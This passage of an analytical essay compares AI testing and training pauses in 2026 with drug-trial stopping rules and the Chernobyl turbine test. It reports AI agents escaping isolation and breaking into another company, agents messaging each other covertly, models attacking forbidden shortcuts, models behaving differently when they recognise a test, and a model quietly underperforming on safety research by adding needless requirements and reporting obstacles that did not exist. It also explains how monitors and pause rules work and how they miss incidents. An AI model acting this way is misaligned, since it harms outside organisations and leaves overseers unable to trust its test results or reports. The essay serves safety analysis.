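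Small improvements of this kind can have large effects. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, a program that raises accuracy on each step from 70 to 90 percent by catching mistakes would raise the completion rate from 3 to 35 percent. A developer that had tested the model only without the program would still have a recorded completion rate of 3 percent.

### Harm that needs long tasks or many agents

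Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of doing something harmful at each step. The chance that it does so at least once is about 2 percent in a 20-step test and 86 percent in a 2,000-step job. In July 2026, OpenAI described failures of this sort that its pre-release tests had missed and that appeared during long-running use inside the company.

The chance of misbehavior at each step may also rise during a job, especially if the model keeps failing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), very difficult hacking exercises were central to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later took the hardest exercises from the same collection and added a shortcut to each, a separate server that held the answer but that the model was not permitted to attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the server in 55 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.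 Easier exercises would probably have revealed less about either model, because a model that can solve the problem has little use for a shortcut.

UK AISI gave Astra a simulated exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Users often leave such limits unstated, so a test with careful instructions can make a model look safer than it will be in practice.

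Other harms occur only when there are many agents. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the Hugging Face incident. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI has since begun to test for such contact between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and how to contact them 43 percent of the time in a sample of its runs on the exercises with planted shortcuts, compared with under 4 percent for Astra. But OpenAI says none of its tests measure how often agents working for the same user contact each other, although it has noticed them doing so inside the company.

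### Effects on jobs

Some effects take years to appear. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University track employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, they reported a relative decline of 13 percent. *No Widespread Displacement*, their update a year later, reported that employment in this group was 19 percent below that of its peers.

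No observation window between two training runs could be long enough to catch an effect like this. Developers also released dozens of models over those years, and changes such as higher interest rates affected hiring too, so nobody could attribute the decline in hiring to a particular scaling step. Governments can respond to such effects, but a developer can't use them to decide whether to take the next step.

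### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported evaluation awareness rates of 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

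The figures come from different models, so they don't show on their own that training caused the increase. But OpenAI has since found that reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during the RL training of its o3 model and newer ones. That training was meant to improve the models' capabilities, so test awareness may be a side effect of making models more capable.

Later models recognize tests more often. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6 percent at Astra's highest effort. The next version showed still more signs of awareness, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and it concluded that the low rate of misbehavior it saw was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

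Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo had earlier found awareness in 16 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43 percent for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo warned that the drop could mean either that the newer model is less aware or that its awareness is less visible. Anthropic says that awareness is significant in its model Mythos 5 and that the model does not always put it into words.

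Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six public models. They built a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, from pairs of prompts that presented the model as talking to either a real user or an evaluator. In every model, the probe separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 94 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. These models were smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the result suggests that testers who count only spoken awareness will underestimate how often models are aware of being tested.

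Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task in which models often cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

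Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respects a warning it encounters while working. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced awareness of being evaluated in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real cases.

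The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have affected their results more than awareness of being tested. Models that identified the purpose correctly passed 61.3 percent of the time. Those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material passed only 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its performance did not change significantly, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. Their test only roughly matched real cases, but a test that models misread can make them look worse than they are, as well as better.

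OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae reports that the clues include made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. The tests may therefore become less reliable as AI is scaled up, like a neutron counter approaching saturation.

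### Underperformance that leaves no trace

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this undetected when testers instruct it to, but this doesn't show whether it does so unprompted.

OpenAI later found something close to the unprompted version. thezvi quotes its report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. When researchers gave Astra safety research to do, they noticed it abandoning working solutions, adding unnecessary requirements and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then built matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and 16 percent when they were described as capabilities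 work. In most of the sessions where researchers had noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the behavior was strategic. He thinks Astra may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them outright, and an instruction to be careful did widen the gap by half. Either way, pre-release tests did not catch the behavior. UK AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research before release and found none.

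A gap of this size would matter in a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a model that could complete half of the hacking tasks in the earlier example underperformed in the same proportion and scored 31 percent. On that example's trend, a model with a third of its effective compute would get the same score. This threefold difference is larger than the 1.5-fold margin in Anthropic's original testing rule, so a developer could pass one test and cross the dangerous level before the next.

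### How long incidents went unnoticed

Incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long a developer might need to watch. The table covers one break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, a group of similar events at Anthropic, and a case of an OpenAI model reaching the internet during training.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
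| Anthropic models break into three organizations during misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI reached that conclusion. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Fortune, the Anthropic dates from Anadolu Agency, and the September dates from the Press Trust of India.

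Business Today reports that OpenAI later replayed the records of the attack through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had designed the system knowing what had happened, so this was an easy test. The September incident is better evidence, because the system flagged a new event within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

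The delay at Hugging Face was therefore different from the delay in the fialuridine trial, where the damage itself took weeks to develop. OpenAI had records of its agents' behavior from the first hour but no system that recognized it. Better monitoring can shorten this kind of delay, but it can't detect effects that have yet to occur.

### What a quiet period proves

Suppose serious incidents happen independently of each other at an average rate of r a day. The chance of seeing none in n days is then e^(−rn). The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a quiet period satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives

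r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

This is the same kind of upper bound as the one for cohorts with no dose-limiting toxicities, with days in place of patients. Two weeks without an incident is compatible with a rate as high as 0.21 incidents a day, or nearly 80 a year. Six months without one is compatible with a rate as high as about six a year. The table adds the waits that Amodei has proposed, and shows what happens if each incident takes nine days to be discovered, as the Hugging Face attack did.

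| Days with no known incident | Incidents could still occur as often as | If each takes nine days to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Every 4.7 days | Every 1.7 days |
| 60 | Every 20 days | Every 17 days |
| 90 | Every 30 days | Every 27 days |
| 182 | Every 61 days | Every 58 days |

Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days could therefore rule out only very frequent incidents. A developer would need three years without an incident to rule out a rate above one a year. Delays in disclosure make incidents even harder for outsiders to rule out. A regulator relying on public announcements would have counted 90 days without an incident after the first of Anthropic's break-ins in April.

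The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, which AI systems rarely do. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 by 11 November. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a six-month window would span two or three versions. The developer could combine their records only by assuming that each new version was no more dangerous than the last, which is what the window is supposed to test. Wider use causes a similar problem. If a company runs ten copies during the window and a thousand afterwards, incidents that each copy causes independently will become a hundred times as frequent.

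Concealment is the most serious problem. If monitors catch only a fraction d of incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate after n days with none detected becomes 3/(d × n). If d is one in ten, two weeks with no detected incidents is compatible with two incidents a day. If the model misbehaves only when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, d is zero and waiting longer reveals nothing.

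### What AI testers can do that doctors cannot

Some of these problems matter less for AI than for drugs because testers can run the same model thousands of times. In its three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of the runs, or 0.17 percent. A hundred runs would have had an 84 percent chance of showing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra never falsified data. By the 3/n rule, the rate under those conditions is probably below 0.015 percent.

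Large numbers of runs can be expensive and hard to review. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out that testing a single agent on one hacking benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Agents produce far more records than people can read, so evaluators use other agents to search them, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. Those agents can miss things too, which lowers d.

Developers can also test a new model through deployment simulation, in which they take records of real tasks, remove the old model's last turn, and let the new model produce its own. Drug companies cannot do the same with a new compound, because they cannot give it to past patients in their past circumstances. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* examined categories of misbehavior whose frequency had changed at least 1.5-fold since the previous model. In 8 of 11 cases, the simulation's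 estimate was closer to the true rate than the previous model's rate was.

OpenAI used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company before it released Astra. The method flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most severe category for either model. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound for that category is about one task in 18,000, so a company that ran 100,000 such tasks a day could still see five or six of these actions daily. Because the new model produces only the last turn, the method can also detect little of the harm that builds up over a long job.

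Astra may have recognized the replays as artificial. Its output mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 0.76 percent of the original records. Several different models had produced the originals, so OpenAI gives more weight to another measure. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol try to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, and Sol chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for a perfect imitation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring, but leaving out those tasks does not rule out awareness that a model didn't put into words.

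Researchers can also look inside a model for unspoken awareness that it is being tested and try to suppress it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, found modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with harmful instructions. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. But suspicion may also help it recognize misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Anthropic also found that the method reduced spoken awareness more than unspoken awareness.

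Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. It also wants them to conduct training-run assessments, which would examine how a model came to be the way it is by studying its checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in RL, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A doctor can't examine a patient as he was a month before he fell ill, except through any samples the clinic kept, but a developer that has saved its checkpoints can test each one to find out when a behavior began.

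## Stopping rules in AI training and the pauses of 2026

A developer that finds dangerous behavior in a new model has to decide whether to stop training and when to start again. In drug trials and reactor startups, much of this is settled in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their work several times between July and November 2026, and mostly decided the terms as they went.

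### What makes a stopping rule work

A stopping rule needs a measurable quantity, so that two people looking at the same records reach the same decision. In a 3+3 trial this is the number of dose-limiting toxicities, and at the Vermont Yankee reactor it was vibration in the steam lines.

Someone also has to write the stopping rule before the results arrive, because once they do, the people in charge have reasons to continue. The doctors running the fialuridine trial, for example, continued it despite worsening side effects because the drug seemed to be working.

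A stopping rule also has to include a condition for resuming. After too many toxicities, a 3+3 trial goes back to the next lower dose, and Vermont Yankee's licence listed what the owner had to send the regulator before raising power further. Without such a condition, a pause ends when the people in charge feel ready, and they're likely to feel ready sooner if every day of the pause costs them money.

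### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the best-known stopping rule in AI. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

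OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI wrote this rule 16 months before it needed it, but the threshold is only partly measurable, because the framework doesn't say how many systems count as "many". In August 2026 the company had to judge whether its new model, Astra, had crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

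On 7 August, before this work was complete, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI began restricting work on the model at once and confirmed the rating on 1 September. Acting on a suspicion was sensible because the evidence took weeks to collect, and it resembles the FDA task force's advice to assume that a drug caused any illness whose cause is unclear.

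The condition for resuming was less well prepared. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, although the framework elsewhere requires them to be in place during development. OpenAI could have specified them at any time since April 2025, but it says it defined the stronger security requirements for its research in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

The threshold for self-improvement has a different weakness. One sign of reaching it is that, for several months, AI produces each new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. If "several" means three, the developer would have trained about three more generations before this sign triggered a stop. The framework also lists an earlier sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, but that is harder to measure.

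### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a stopping rule based on what a model does. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity for each fragment of text it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

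OpenAI's rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because an unexplained warning is enough to stop. In Rennes, when doctors suspected that one volunteer had had a stroke, the others still took another dose. An hour is also short compared with the more than 30 hours between the agents' escape and their break-in during the Hugging Face attack.

But stopping by default makes false alarms disruptive. Suppose, hypothetically, that the monitor checks 100,000 sessions a day and wrongly raises the highest alert in one of every 10,000. Staff must then disprove ten false alarms a day, each within half an hour. They could raise the alert threshold, but the monitor would then miss more real breaches. Monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The rule gives no condition for restarting after a real alarm.

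OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that must give permission before a model in the company's research systems produces any output. Once a person or the monitor decides to stop a task, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If the service fails, it blocks every request. Similarly, in many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, which drop into the core if the power fails.

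### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

In late September, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should establish before and during an RL run. Ideally, the developer's documents would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

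The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognizes tests and set thresholds that block further work, keep records that agents can't alter, and install a monitor that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only RL training, so they don't apply once employees or customers start using the model.

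OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A reactor company can argue from physics that the next plateau will resemble the last, and the remaining uncertainty is small enough to test. An AI developer can't make that argument, so its safety case has to rest more on containment and monitoring, which limit the damage if its predictions are wrong.

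thezvi thinks the guidelines are far better than current practice but notes a gap. They do not appear to count an attempt at harm as an incident if something prevented it. A blocked escape attempt is a warning, like the moderate side effects in accelerated titration. A rule that counted only successful escapes would tell a developer that its barriers had held, but not that a model had started trying to get past them.

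### The pauses

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face attack | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Different for each task | New security controls for each task |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack, and later Astra's hacking ability | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Safer training environments and wider monitoring |
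| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra possibly Critical | Astra work without the stricter controls | Different for each task | Meeting the stricter controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs, and new safety requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably break-ins by its models during tests | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Unclear |
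| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | That run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Up to 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra less honest and less careful about permissions than GPT-6 Astra | Its public release | Permanently | None |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

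The pauses in Astra's development come closest to following a rule written beforehand. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical threshold. But OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It restarted its largest run, on a future version of the model, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. By then it had specified new safeguards, so it arguably kept to the wording of its rule. Still, OpenAI's judgment did more than the rule to determine what stopped.

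The two-week pause was mostly improvised. The framework's rules for halting depend on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models only High, which was below the threshold for a halt. Its agents' break-in at another company therefore did not trigger one. Drug trials count actual injuries, but OpenAI's framework had no equivalent measure. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure.

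In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run after its monitor raised an alert, as the 30-minute rule requires. OpenAI apparently decided separately to extend the halt to all of its most capable models, and reports disagree about why. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* attributes the wider halt to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It adds that OpenAI would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

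OpenAI tested its safeguards before it resumed training. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But the company ran the test itself and decided when the result was good enough. In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

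GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI had already trained the model and cancelled only its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, and the company hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether OpenAI had decided beforehand how large a decline from the previous model would block a release. Such a rule would be easy to write, since a developer can give the new model and its predecessor the same tests. However, a new model that is better at recognizing the tests could pass by behaving well only during them.

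In February, Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause, so it had none when it acted in the summer, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out. Its November delay was planned, and is closer to a hold point than to a stopping rule. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. That figure doesn't show how many remain, and outsiders will have no way to tell in January whether progress has been satisfactory.

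### Smaller runs before the largest one

OpenAI's handling of its largest RL run is the closest AI parallel to dose escalation. On 18 August, the company said it was holding the run back while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later.

OpenAI did not publish how much smaller the first runs were or what result would have kept the large one on hold, both of which a trial protocol would have included. In its August post, the company promised evidence from the smaller runs, but in its September post it said only that the large run had restarted after new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting then, so the company seems to have paced itself as much by the security of each training environment as by the size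 of each run.

The ratio matters because a small run gives rare behavior fewer chances to appear. Suppose a small run contains n training episodes, none of them with a serious incident. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n per episode. If the large run has R times as many episodes, the number of incidents to expect in it could be as high as

(3/n) × (R × n) = 3R

With R = 16, the bound is 48 incidents. If the developer first does a run of n episodes and then one of 4n, both without incidents, the bound falls to 16 × 3/5, or about 10. An intermediate run helps a great deal, but two clean runs can't show that the large one will be free of incidents. The calculation assumes that the incident rate stays constant, but a longer run produces a more capable model, which may behave differently.

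Smaller runs would be more informative if developers counted blocked attempts as well as successful ones, because attempts are more frequent than successes. For example, a developer could commit to doing runs at one sixteenth and one quarter of the planned size, and to stopping if either produces more than a stated number of confirmed attempts. It would restart only after finding the cause and repeating the run that failed.

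After the September incident, OpenAI retested its barriers, which shows whether a model can still get out. Repeating the training run is also important because it would show whether training still produces a model that tries to get out.

### Thresholds set in advance for the whole industry

Developers that pause alone put themselves at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said its September halt came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Several proposals would therefore set common thresholds.

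In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, in which Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend first specifying when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Anthropic's transfer of engineers in November was a voluntary step of this kind.

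Redirection sets a company back less than a halt if the alarm is false, so companies have less reason to resist it. But it is a weaker rule, because the dangerous research may continue with fewer people. Fist and Khan's team is not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so it favors preparations that would be worthwhile even if the risks prove small, such as having companies disclose how far they have automated their research. Without that information, outsiders could not set a sensible threshold or tell when a company had crossed it.

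Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a stricter rule on 22 November. In Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he asks developers to agree on a capability ceiling and not to exceed it until they can monitor their models better. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for successive thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only by demonstrating adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the models.

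OpenAI would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. The logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely fragments, and GPT-4 among about 2.5. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about two fragments, but he does not know which abilities, and he does not propose this range as the ceiling.

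A stopping rule based on perplexity would have a numerical threshold, which the phrase "many hardened systems" lacks. However, companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text, and a low perplexity doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Perplexity also doesn't capture gains that come after pretraining, so Pachocki wants to combine it with other measures.

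## Chernobyl's turbine test and limits set aside under pressure

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is the usual example of operators who broke safety rules because they were in a hurry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), mostly blamed the operators in INSAG-1, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). It revised much of this judgment in INSAG-7, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Some of the rules the operators were said to have broken had never existed, and the reactor had defects that its designers knew about.

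### The purpose of the test

A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even when the plant loses outside power. Chernobyl's designers planned to get some of it from the plant's turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of this backup. Tests at the plant in 1982, 1984 and 1985 didn't settle whether it worked. In the 1985 test the turbine's power faded too quickly, so the staff wanted to try new voltage regulators, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

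The plant's staff planned the next attempt at the turbine test for 25 April 1986, just before Unit 4 shut down for maintenance. The reactor was to produce 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat during the test, at most about a third of its full power.

### 25 and 26 April 1986

By 14:00 on 25 April the crew had lowered the reactor to half power. They disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked them to keep generating and didn't let them reduce power further until about 23:00, so the reactor ran at half power without emergency cooling for about nine hours.

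A new shift took over at midnight, with the reactor at 760 megawatts. At 00:28 the power fell to about 30 megawatts, roughly 1 percent of full power. INSAG-1 attributed the fall to an operator's mistake, but INSAG later accepted that the cause was unknown. Xenon had built up in the core, so the crew withdrew most of the control rods to raise the power again. By 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at about 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test there, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

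The crew shut off steam to the turbine at 01:23:04. As the turbine slowed, so did the four cooling pumps it was powering, and more of the water in the core turned to steam. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later the instruments signalled a dangerous rise in power, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The reactor was destroyed within seconds.

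The operating rules required the crew to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. Engineers count in equivalents because a rod's effect depends on how far it is inserted. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor had 24 at midnight. By 01:00 the number was below 15, and later reconstructions usually put the final figure at about eight. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and became unreliable during the test.

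### Why the shutdown raised the power

Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When water turned to steam, the graphite went on slowing neutrons but fewer were absorbed, so k rose. This effect is called a positive void coefficient, where a void is a steam bubble. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the water also slows the neutrons, so steam weakens the chain reaction.

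In a core with fresh fuel and extra absorbers, losing all the water would have lowered k by about two dollars (a dollar is the margin between criticality and prompt criticality). After long operation, with the fuel partly used up and the absorbers removed, it would have raised k by four to five dollars. If k rose in proportion to the steam content of the core, an increase of 20 to 25 percentage points in steam was enough to use up the whole margin. At normal power, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a rise in power tended to correct itself, but at 200 megawatts, with most of the control rods out, a rise in power made more steam, which raised the power further.

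The control rods made this worse. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. A shutdown drove the rod down, and the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose in the bottom of the core before the absorbing part had entered the top far enough to have much effect.

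The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they needed about three seconds to push out the water, the same time that passed between the button press and the alarms. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

A Soviet commission led by N. A. Shteynberg examined calculations of how the shutdown would have worked with different numbers of rods in the core. INSAG reprinted the commission's 1991 report with its own.

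| Equivalent rods in the core | Effect of the emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | A strong reduction in k |
| About 15, the permitted minimum | A reduction of less than one dollar in the first six seconds |
| 7 | An increase in k for the first eight seconds |

The minimum of 15 rods was therefore too low to be safe. The operators thought it was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread across the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

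Engineers had discovered the defect in the rods two and a half years earlier, in late 1983, during startup tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. Those in charge of the startups proposed a new rod design and a limit on how many rods could be fully withdrawn. The chief designer told other plants that he would impose such a limit, but never did. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Staged testing had found the defect, but the plant could go on to full power without fixing it.

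INSAG considers the rods probably decisive in the final surge but doesn't claim to know exactly what started it. A pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have caused a very similar accident. Dyatlov objected to other parts of the revised account. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the claim that the high water flow had caused boiling at the bottom of the core.

### Which rules the operators broke

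Soviet experts gave the first public account of the accident in Vienna in August 1986. They described an improbable combination of violations by the operators, and INSAG found this plausible. Others repeated the account, and *Accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant and its consequences* refers to "an almost incredible series of errors". The Soviet experts did not mention the defect in the rods, and INSAG later wrote that its first report would have been different if they had.

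| What the operators did | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Ran all eight main pumps | Unsatisfactory | Not forbidden, but the flow through some pumps broke the rules |
| Disconnected the emergency core cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had |
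| Blocked the automatic shutdown for the loss of both turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Required at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Kept too few control rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

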